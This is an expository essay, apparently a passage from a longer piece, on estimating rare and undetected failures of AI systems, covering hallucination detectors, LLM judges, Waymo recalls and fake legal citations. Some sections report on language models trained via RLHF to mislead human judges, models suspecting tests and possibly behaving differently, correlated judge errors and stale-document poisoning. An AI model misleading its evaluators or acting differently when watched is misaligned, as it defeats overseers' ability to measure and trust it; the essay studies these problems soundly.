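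When failures are rare, it may take thousands of answers to see a single one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by sampling from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results to estimate the probability for the original model.

To make a test more like real use, OpenAI researchers gave new models the opening parts of real, anonymised conversations with earlier models and let them write the next answer. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that the models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method was right 92% of the time about whether a type of error would become more or less common. By the rule of three,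 even if 100,000 simulated conversations contain no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 33,000, or about 300 failures in ten million uses.

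## Whether errors become harder to detect as models grow

A test that finds no failures is reassuring only if the grader would have recognised one. The results of two experiments seem to conflict on whether failures become harder to recognise as models grow. Hron and colleagues found that larger models' hallucinations were harder to detect, whereas Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that detection improved with size across 25 models.

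### Detectors for the knowledge-graph models

Hron and colleagues had each of their knowledge-graph models complete every training fact five times. For each model, they trained separate detectors in two sizes on 90% of its completions and kept the rest for tuning and testing. The smaller kind ("head") added a new output layer to the model and left its other weights unchanged. The larger kind ("full") started as a copy of the model, and all its weights could change during training. Some detectors classified finished triplets, while others used the model's internal activity as it generated the triplet to flag the first wrong token.

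The full detectors did better than the smaller ones. A full detector doesn't have to keep any of the model's other abilities, so its results should be close to the best the model could do at checking its own answers.

Hron and colleagues found that detection scores fell as the judged model grew, with the lowest scores for the largest and longest-trained models. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Accuracy generally rose with model size, but they did not rely on it because a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate when only 5% of answers are wrong. Each full detector was as large as the model it judged, so AUC-PR fell even though the detectors grew too.

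### Precision and base rates

A detector gives each answer a score and flags answers that score above a threshold. Recall is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. The precision-recall curve shows this trade-off, and AUC-PR summarizes the curve in one number.

Lee and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead. This curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers that the detector flags. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

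Precision depends on how many answers are wrong in the first place:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

Here π is the share of answers that are wrong, known as the base rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers:

| Per 1,000 answers | 40% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 360 | 45 |
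| Correct answers flagged | 60 | 95 |
| Precision | 86% | 32% |
| Wrong answers missed | 40 | 5 |

The detector is equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones in both cases. Its precision falls because there are now 19 correct answers for every wrong one, and these correct answers produce more false alarms.

AUC-PR depends on the base rate too. As Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, a detector that guesses at random has an AUC-PR equal to the share of positives, which is 0.40 in the first case here and 0.05 in the second. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both. The effect is smaller for a good detector. The curve recall = (false-alarm rate)^0.046, which passes through the point in the table, has an AUROC of 0.96 at any base rate, but its AUC-PR is 0.96 when 40% of answers are wrong and 0.87 when 5% are. The drop can be much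 larger with other curves and base rates. In a simulation in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, a detector of rare cases had an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision (an estimate of AUC-PR) of only 0.32.

Hron and colleagues wrongly state that AUC-PR does not depend on the share of hallucinations. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the imbalance between hallucinations and correct answers strongly affected their detectors and that they did not adjust for it. Their larger models hallucinated less, so one would expect AUC-PR to fall even if errors had stayed equally easy to tell from correct answers. The result therefore neither establishes nor rules out that larger models make errors that are harder to detect.

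Low precision is still a practical problem. With 5% of answers wrong, a reviewer would have to check about two false alarms for every real error. Raising the threshold enough to bring precision back to 86% would mean catching only 80% of the errors, on the curve above. The detector would then miss 10 errors per 1,000 answers, still far fewer than the 40 it missed when 40% of answers were wrong.

### Probes that read ready-made answers

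Lee and colleagues tested whether probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, could tell true answers from false ones as the model read them. They used released models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and answers from three benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.917 for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.970 with 32 billion, and from 0.955 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion to 0.979 with 70 billion. Lee and colleagues describe the increase as monotonic, but on a set of dialogues AUROC was slightly lower for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the 14-billion-parameter one (0.968 against 0.974).

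All the models read the same texts, so the share of false answers was constant and base rates can't explain the improvement. But the experiment varied only the size of the model reading the answers, and the errors came from the benchmarks. The result shows that larger models more clearly represent the difference between true and false statements supplied to them, which fits Hron and colleagues' finding that larger detectors work better. It doesn't show whether a larger model's own errors are easier to detect.

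A small pilot by Lee and colleagues suggests the distinction matters. A probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.943 on ready-made TruthfulQA answers. When they took the main direction in the activations that separated true from false and applied it to 817 answers the model had written itself, it scored 0.477, no better than guessing.

The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Hron and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
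|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, trained only on facts | 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, released models |
| Text to judge | The model's own completions | The same benchmark answers for every model |
| Basis for labels | Match with the training data | Benchmark labels |
| Access to the model | Internal activations, and all weights for full detectors | Internal activations only |
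| Share of wrong answers | Falls as models grow | The same for every model |
| Measure | AUC-PR | AUROC |

The conflict therefore largely disappears. AUC-PR can fall while AUROC stays the same or rises, and the two studies also asked different questions.

### Detecting a model's own errors

A more direct test would run the same detector on answers from models of different sizes and compare AUROC. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) came close to this in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. They had a small model read a source document and another model's answer, then used the small model's activations to judge whether the answer contradicted or went beyond the source. The best-performing small model, with 9 billion parameters, scored 0.840 on answers from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 0.843 with 13 billion and 0.828 with 70 billion, and 0.849 on answers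 from GPT-4. A second small model showed a similar pattern. The differences are small and show no consistent trend, so the larger models' errors apparently weren't much harder to detect. However, the detector could read the document these errors were about, and an error made from memory, such as a false birthday, may be harder to catch.

The size of the reader made little difference either. Across seven readers with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, the best scores differed by 2.3 points.

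Other experiments tried to detect errors using signals from the model that wrote the answer. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the best detector's AUROC on a set of commonsense questions rose from 0.59 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.67 for the one with 8 billion parameters. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes and found no usable signal in models with fewer than about 400 million parameters, but did find one in some larger models. These results suggest that errors become easier to detect as models grow, but only among fairly small models, and an AUROC of 0.67 is poor.

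*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) reports similar detection for three sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3, but the scores are AUC-PR and have to be compared with the base rate of hallucinations. On one question set, detection scored 0.69 for the smallest model, where random flagging would have scored 0.65 because 65% of the model's answers were hallucinations.

The kinds of error that remain can also change as models grow. *Beyond Facts* (2025) finds that larger models make fewer factual errors but still give answers that ignore part of a request. Fact-checking therefore detects a smaller share of their failures, even if it catches false statements as reliably as before.

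### When people judge the answers

People may overlook more errors if training rewards a model for convincing them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that rewards answers people prefer. They used two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

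For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

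Training increased how often people approved the output by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved its correctness. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
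| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Undetected failures on these problems therefore rose by 50–62% while the failure rate stayed the same. With the first reward, people's overall error rate on the questions reached 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the judges' tests. The judges were at least as careful as before, since they spent about as much time and wrote slightly more tests for the programs.

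When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The experiment did not vary model size, so it can't show that scaling has the same effect, though a more capable model might exploit such a reward more easily. More time or better tools might also have helped the judges. Zhou and colleagues had already found that people often accept wrong answers, but they did not isolate the effect of this kind of training.

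### When models judge the answers

Using another model as the judge avoids some limits of human judges, but it works badly if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

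More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. The published regression implies 74% agreement between two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52% between two that are each one standard deviation below.

An invented example shows how this affects a judge that compares answers with its own. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge also gets 15 of those wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 52% of those 15, the judge accepts about 8 of the model's 30 errors. Suppose a better model gets only 10 questions wrong, but these are so hard that the judge also gets 8 of them wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 74% of those 8, the judge accepts about 6 of the 10 errors. The share of errors that the judge misses rises from 26% to 59%, but the number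 it misses falls from about 8 to about 6.

Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will reject the correct answer. If the judge stays the same while new models improve, progress can look smaller than it is.

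Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how much two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree only as much as two independent models with the same accuracy would. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of about the same ability from other developers.

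Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers without access to the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this reflects real quality, but the correlation was still 0.35–0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judged 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family to be correct, and 67% of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% against 41%.

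Larger judges were less biased toward models similar to themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the model it judged was 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B. It was 0.60 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.42 for Qwen2.5 72B. Greater capability makes models' mistakes more alike, but it may also reduce how much that similarity biases a judge.

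Faulty benchmarks could explain some of the agreement among the best models. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models may both give the correct answer and appear to share an error. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Neither study measured how much of the trend this explains. Both also relied on multiple-choice questions to measure similarity. Shared errors should matter less if the judge has a reliable reference answer.

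A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine leading models from seven families whether one statement followed from another, and compared their votes with those of 100 people per item. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges, and the best single model did at least as well as the panel. Under the standard formula for equally correlated votes, n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. Nine judges are equivalent to two if ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.3.

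Choosing a different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automated judge, and that more expensive models did not remove the correlation. The paper notes that some of these errors may come from unstated conventions among the human raters, which no judge could have known.

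### Detectors on new models and new data

A detector that works well on today's model may not work on its successor. *CHORD* (2026) tested three established kinds of probe on three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The probes performed well on the model they were trained on but close to chance on the other two. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), a detector of faulty reasoning steps had an AUROC of 0.33 to 0.59 on models it wasn't trained on. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones.

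Transfer between datasets is better but uneven. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained detectors on one collection of document-based answers and tested them on another. They scored 0.84–0.94 on question answering but only 0.64–0.70 on summaries, although the training data included summaries. The gap was wider in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), where a detector scored 0.95 on artificial questions about medical research papers and 0.47 on questions from a medical licensing exam. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), no method scored above 0.53 on questions about financial documents.

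Some detectors transfer better. *TriLens* (2026) reports an average of 0.91 on familiar datasets and 0.85 on others, with no result below 0.79. Lee and colleagues suggest that transfer is often harder because the direction that separates true from false answers changes between datasets. In their data, this direction was similar in two halves of TruthfulQA (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical) but almost unrelated between datasets (0.12). Even after they adapted a probe with 500 examples from the new dataset, its average AUROC was only 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on that dataset.

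Errors that researchers plant can also be a poor substitute for natural ones. A method that had detected sabotaged programs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993, did little better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tried it on the errors of their own trained model. Detection rates measured on older models or artificial errors therefore aren't a safe basis for estimating how many of a new model's failures go undetected.

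### Models that suspect a test

Even a perfect detector can't find failures that a model avoids only during tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that probes could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of all six models studied. It also recounts that an outside evaluator declined to assess another model's alignment because that model too often said it suspected a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the signal probes detect grows with model size as a power law, but *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) finds no such simple law in 11 models, and in some families the trend was irregular or reversed. A probe may also respond to differences in wording, so a strong signal does not prove that a model behaves differently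 when tested. If it does, more questions and better graders won't help, because the test measures behaviour that users won't get. A model that suspects a test still can't supply a fact it never learned, but it could abstain more often than in ordinary use, which would make its hallucination rate look too low.

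## Records from deployed systems

Records of ordinary use largely avoid the problem of models behaving differently when they detect a test. They also cover more inputs than almost any test, including some that no tester would have thought of. Driving provides the longest record of a long-tail problem. Most miles are easy, but a car occasionally encounters a flooded road, a closed lane or a police officer directing traffic by hand.

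### How many miles it takes

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. They started from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

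Less severe outcomes are easier to measure. Human drivers caused about 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so the same calculation for injuries gives only 3.9 million miles.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It covers about 4 million miles a week, so another 275 million would take around 16 months. But these are miles with paying passengers, and the software keeps changing. Waymo pools the miles from all versions, although a new version starts with none of its own.

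Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it has too few miles. At the national rate, one would expect about three deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that its cars are safer. If the cars' true death rate were half the human rate, Waymo would need roughly 2.5 billion miles for an 80% chance of confirming that they were safer.

### Does scaling improve driving?

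Waymo researchers studied scaling directly in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). They trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model used five seconds of traffic to predict how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. It predicted one small movement at a time, much as a language model predicts words.

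The driving models' predictions improved steadily with computation. With ten times the computation, the best model would be about 4.3 times larger and train on 2.8 times as many examples. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving requires less stored knowledge and more examples to cover uncommon situations.

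They then had the models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures roughly followed

failures ≈ a × C^(−b) + K

where C is the computation used in training, and a, b and K are constants. K is the number of failures that would remain however much computation went into training. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that such a floor may come from their limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified inputs, so better data might lower it. They also caution that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law.

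The training data included construction zones, road closures and emergency vehicles, and the researchers chose the simulated scenarios for being interesting and diverse. But the published result combines all failures into one number, so it doesn't show whether scale helps with rare cases. Suppose 2 of 100 failures are caused by construction zones. If scaling halves the other 98 and leaves those 2 unchanged, the total still falls to 51.

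The models are also limited by their inputs, which consist of the shape of the road, the state of traffic lights, and the positions and movements of road users. These inputs don't include cones or closure signs. Adding parameters won't help a model detect a closure if it receives no information about it.

### A strong average and a repeated failure

Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. The human figure includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%.

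An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller benefit, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists 13 cases from the spring of 2026 in which its cars drove into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones planned in advance. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

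Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and resumed freeway service on 25 June. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The department said the incidents had followed earlier corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them.

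The safety record could not have revealed this problem, because it covers only crashes on surface streets. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Even if the record had included freeways and all 13 spring incidents had ended in injury crashes, the overall reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can remain excellent while the cars repeatedly mishandle one rare situation.

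Waymo argues that its low crash rates show that its cars can handle the challenging situations human drivers face. This argument is good for situations that often cause crashes, such as another driver running a red light, but much weaker for situations that are rare or usually end without harm.

The spring incidents also happened on only three days, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars in a fleet run similar software, so if one mishandles a closure, others are likely to as well. A million miles driven by one fleet therefore provide less evidence than a million independent miles would.

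### The remedies so far

The remedies that Waymo has described each targeted a known failure. For construction zones, it changed the software to recognise them better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. For flooded roads, Waymo tightened weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The large number of miles driven helped to find these failures but did not fix them, although engineers may have used additional training data for some of the software changes.

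Targeted fixes have not always worked, however. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the incident through field monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and later updated its software. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, because most of the recorded violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

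Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned police officers directing traffic, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update to fix this on 6 November. Waymo filed the other after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and it still had no final fix on 28 November, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). Driverless rides on city streets continue, as do freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

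These recurrences show that a patch for known incidents may not cover the next variation. Nobody has published a comparison of patching and using a larger model on the same closures, so the recurrences don't show that a larger model would have done better.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide one of the few public records of hallucinations in real use. Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and AI at HEC Paris, maintains a database of legal decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. The total has risen quickly:

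| Date | Cases in the database | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of May 2025 | 129 | The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* |
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | Jones (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases* |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) |

The cumulative total can only grow, apart from corrections, so the number of cases added each month is more informative. It rose from roughly 55 in the first interval to about 125 in the second. Some of the added cases may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

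Even a rise in new cases doesn't show that models are inventing citations more often. The number of recorded cases depends on four quantities:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share containing an invention × share noticed × share recorded

Use of AI has grown, and judges and opposing lawyers now have more reason to check citations. Publicity may also lead more people to report cases to the database. In the following invented example, the failure rate falls fivefold while use rises tenfold:

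| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 5% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of these noticed and recorded | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded cases | 50 | 300 |
| Unrecorded cases | 450 | 700 |

The number of failures doubles and the number of recorded cases rises sixfold, although each filing is one-fifth as likely to contain a false citation. Unrecorded cases rise from 450 to 700, but fall from 4.5% to 0.7% of filings. Courts have reason to worry about the total because every false citation takes time to deal with, but someone deciding whether to trust a model needs the rate.

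The real figures could differ greatly from these. Newer models rarely invented citations when Queen and Zou repeated an old test, so a falling rate is plausible, but the court counts can't show whether the rate is falling. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how many filings used AI and how many invented citations went unnoticed.

The users may also have changed. People representing themselves account for most of the US cases, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn that Willison quotes on his weblog. She notes that these litigants depend on free or low-cost tools. If more of them start using AI, the share of filings with invented citations could rise even if every model improves, because they may use weaker models and be less able to check the output.

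### Errors that nobody reports

Driving and court records are more complete than most records of AI failures. US rules require Waymo to report even minor crashes, and its cars' sensors record them. In court, the opposing side has a strong incentive to look up a suspicious citation. This makes it fairly easy to expose a case that doesn't exist, though it takes more work to catch a real case that a model has subtly misrepresented.

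Most chatbot errors leave no comparable record. A user who believes a chatbot's wrong answer about someone's birthday has no reason to report it. Complaints and incident reports therefore over-represent errors that somebody noticed and considered serious, and a lack of complaints may mean that the model was right or that users believed its mistakes.

Neither record can be used to compare models by size, because the court totals combine many chatbots and Waymo's crash statistics combine different versions of software and hardware. Waymo's analyses found the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles, but these totals overlap, so they don't show whether newer software drives better. Remote assistance and limits on where the cars may drive also contribute to the safety record.

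Separating the results by software version would help, but driving conditions can also change between versions. A company that trusts a new version more may send it to harder places, so the failure rate could rise even if the new version drives better than the old one on the same roads. Before Waymo began driverless freeway service, its record could not include a driverless car entering a freeway construction zone, even if the software would have handled one badly.

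## Targeted methods compared with scale

Waymo's repairs for construction zones and school buses are hard to judge because no one tested a larger model in the same situations. Such comparisons are easier with language models. The ideal experiment tests a small model and a large one, each with and without the targeted method. Suppose the small model answers 30% of questions correctly, the large one 40%, and the small one with the method 45%. The method then helps more than the extra size. If the large model with the method scores 55%, the two gains add up, but if it scores 46%, the extra size adds almost nothing once the method is in place. Few studies report all four results, so most of the comparisons below are missing at least one.

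### Retrieval and rare facts

With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then read the answer instead of recalling it. An obscure birthday needs to appear only once in the collection, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to a fact to store it efficiently.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) compared retrieval with scale on 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, such as who directed a given film. It used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on well-known subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least-known subjects, accuracy was 15% for GPT-Neo with 6 billion parameters, 16% with 20 billion, and 19% for GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. With one retrieved Wikipedia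 paragraph per question, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 without retrieval on these questions.

Retrieval also helped GPT-3, but by less than one might expect. It corrected the answers to 17% of all questions and spoiled 10% that GPT-3 had answered correctly on its own, for a net gain of 7 points. The published figures imply that the result depended almost entirely on whether the search had found the right paragraph:

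| GPT-3's accuracy | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph contains the answer (42% of questions) | 51% | 84% |
| Paragraph does not contain it (58%) | 22% | 10% |

An irrelevant paragraph therefore halved GPT-3's accuracy on the questions it accompanied. If GPT-3 had ignored every irrelevant paragraph, it would have answered 51% of all questions correctly instead of 41%. Mallen and colleagues achieved part of this gain by retrieving paragraphs only for questions about less popular subjects. Their best system, which also had the model write some background text, reached 46.5%. Skipping unnecessary searches also gave the model fewer words to process, which cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half.

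These models are old, and the search program returned only one paragraph, so current systems should do much better on the same questions. The comparison still shows why retrieval suits rare facts. A model ten times larger can learn facts that appear less often in its training data, but a search program can find a page that was never in that data.

### Web search and claims that the source does not support

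*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on harder questions, which need more than one fact from one page. It has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research and programming, and another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge then looked up the source, read the full text where it could, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or did not support the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that failed this check or, for programming, the share of responses with an invented package, function or similar error. It therefore isn't comparable with the rates from AA-Omniscience.

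Web search cut the average hallucination rate from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Larger models also had lower rates. Without search, the rate was 85% for GPT-5-nano, 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5, and it was 80% for Claude Haiku and 60% for Claude Opus. Search therefore lowered the rate by 16 to 30 points, while moving from the smallest to the largest model in a family lowered it by 13 to 20. Fan and colleagues did not test the small models with search, so we don't know from this study whether a small model with search would match a large one without it.

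The averages also include cases where search did not help. With search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 34% to 36%, and Opus's rate on programming rose from 26% to 29%.

The results on research questions matter most for undetected failures. Suppose a reader checks only whether each cited paper exists and its details are correct. The reader will catch false references but miss claims that a real paper does not support:

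| Per 100 claims | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Caught, because the reference is wrong | 28.1 | 6.4 | 38.6 | 7.0 |
| Missed, because the reference is genuine | 47.2 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 22.6 |

For GPT-5.2, search removed 23 hallucinated claims per 100, but this reader would have caught 22 of them anyway. The number of errors the reader missed barely changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by half for Opus. The share of errors that the reader catches dropped from 37% to 12% for GPT-5.2 and from 46% to 24% for Opus. A reader who is used to spotting invented references may therefore trust a model with search too much.

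Part of the problem is that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from a search result, so the models may have cited papers after seeing only a summary. Better tools could fix that without a larger model. The judge is also less reliable on content, where it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, compared with 97% for references.

### When the retrieved text is wrong

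A relevant document can still be wrong, for example because it is out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed. In one case, doctors used to recommend beta blockers routinely after some heart attacks. They first asked the model about each case without a document. If the model gave the current answer, they asked again with a short statement of the old advice in the prompt.

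One outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, and 4 of 33 in software and platform policy. Retrieved text can therefore make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

Much of this effect comes from the prompt's wording. In the main tests, the prompt described the outdated document as the most current one and told the model to follow it if it conflicted with prior knowledge, so a model that did was arguably following instructions. With a neutral heading and no such instruction, the document still overturned 30% of medical answers for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and 37% for Qwen2.5 (7 billion). With the instruction, these figures rose to 66% and 75%. Ahmed and colleagues don't state which wording they used for GPT-5.5, so its 89% may not reflect ordinary use.

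Size had no consistent effect. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the outdated document overturned when the prompt told models to follow it:

| | Qwen2.5, 7 → 72 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 → 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 76% → 85% | 66% → 91% |
| Law | 62% → 61% | 20% → 35% |
| Software | 35% → 25% | 29% → 17% |
| Platform policy | 54% → 41% | 42% → 41% |

In a separate test, scale and a targeted method worked better together than either did alone. The models were given the same old document with two different dates for the question, one before the advice changed and one after. When the prompt included only the dates, even the large models rarely switched to the new answer. When it also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in at least 47. The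 small models improved much less.

Search programs can also favour newer documents, which reduced the share of overturned answers by 5 to 10 percentage points when the documents' dates were correct. When the dates were wrong, the program never chose the current document. Retrieval is still valuable when the document is right. In the medical tests, a current document corrected 97–100% of the answers that six open models had got wrong.

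False context can also come from a model's own earlier mistake or from another program. *PHRBench* (2026) added either true or false background statements to 460 questions on science and programming, and tested 18 models. The false statements lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average compared with the true ones. Larger models lost more points:

| Model | Accuracy with true context | With false context | Relative loss | Responses that corrected the false statement |
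|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 16% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 52.2% | 44.2% | 15% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.2% | 31.9% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 48.4% | 40.9% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.0% | 43.8% | 5% | 26% |
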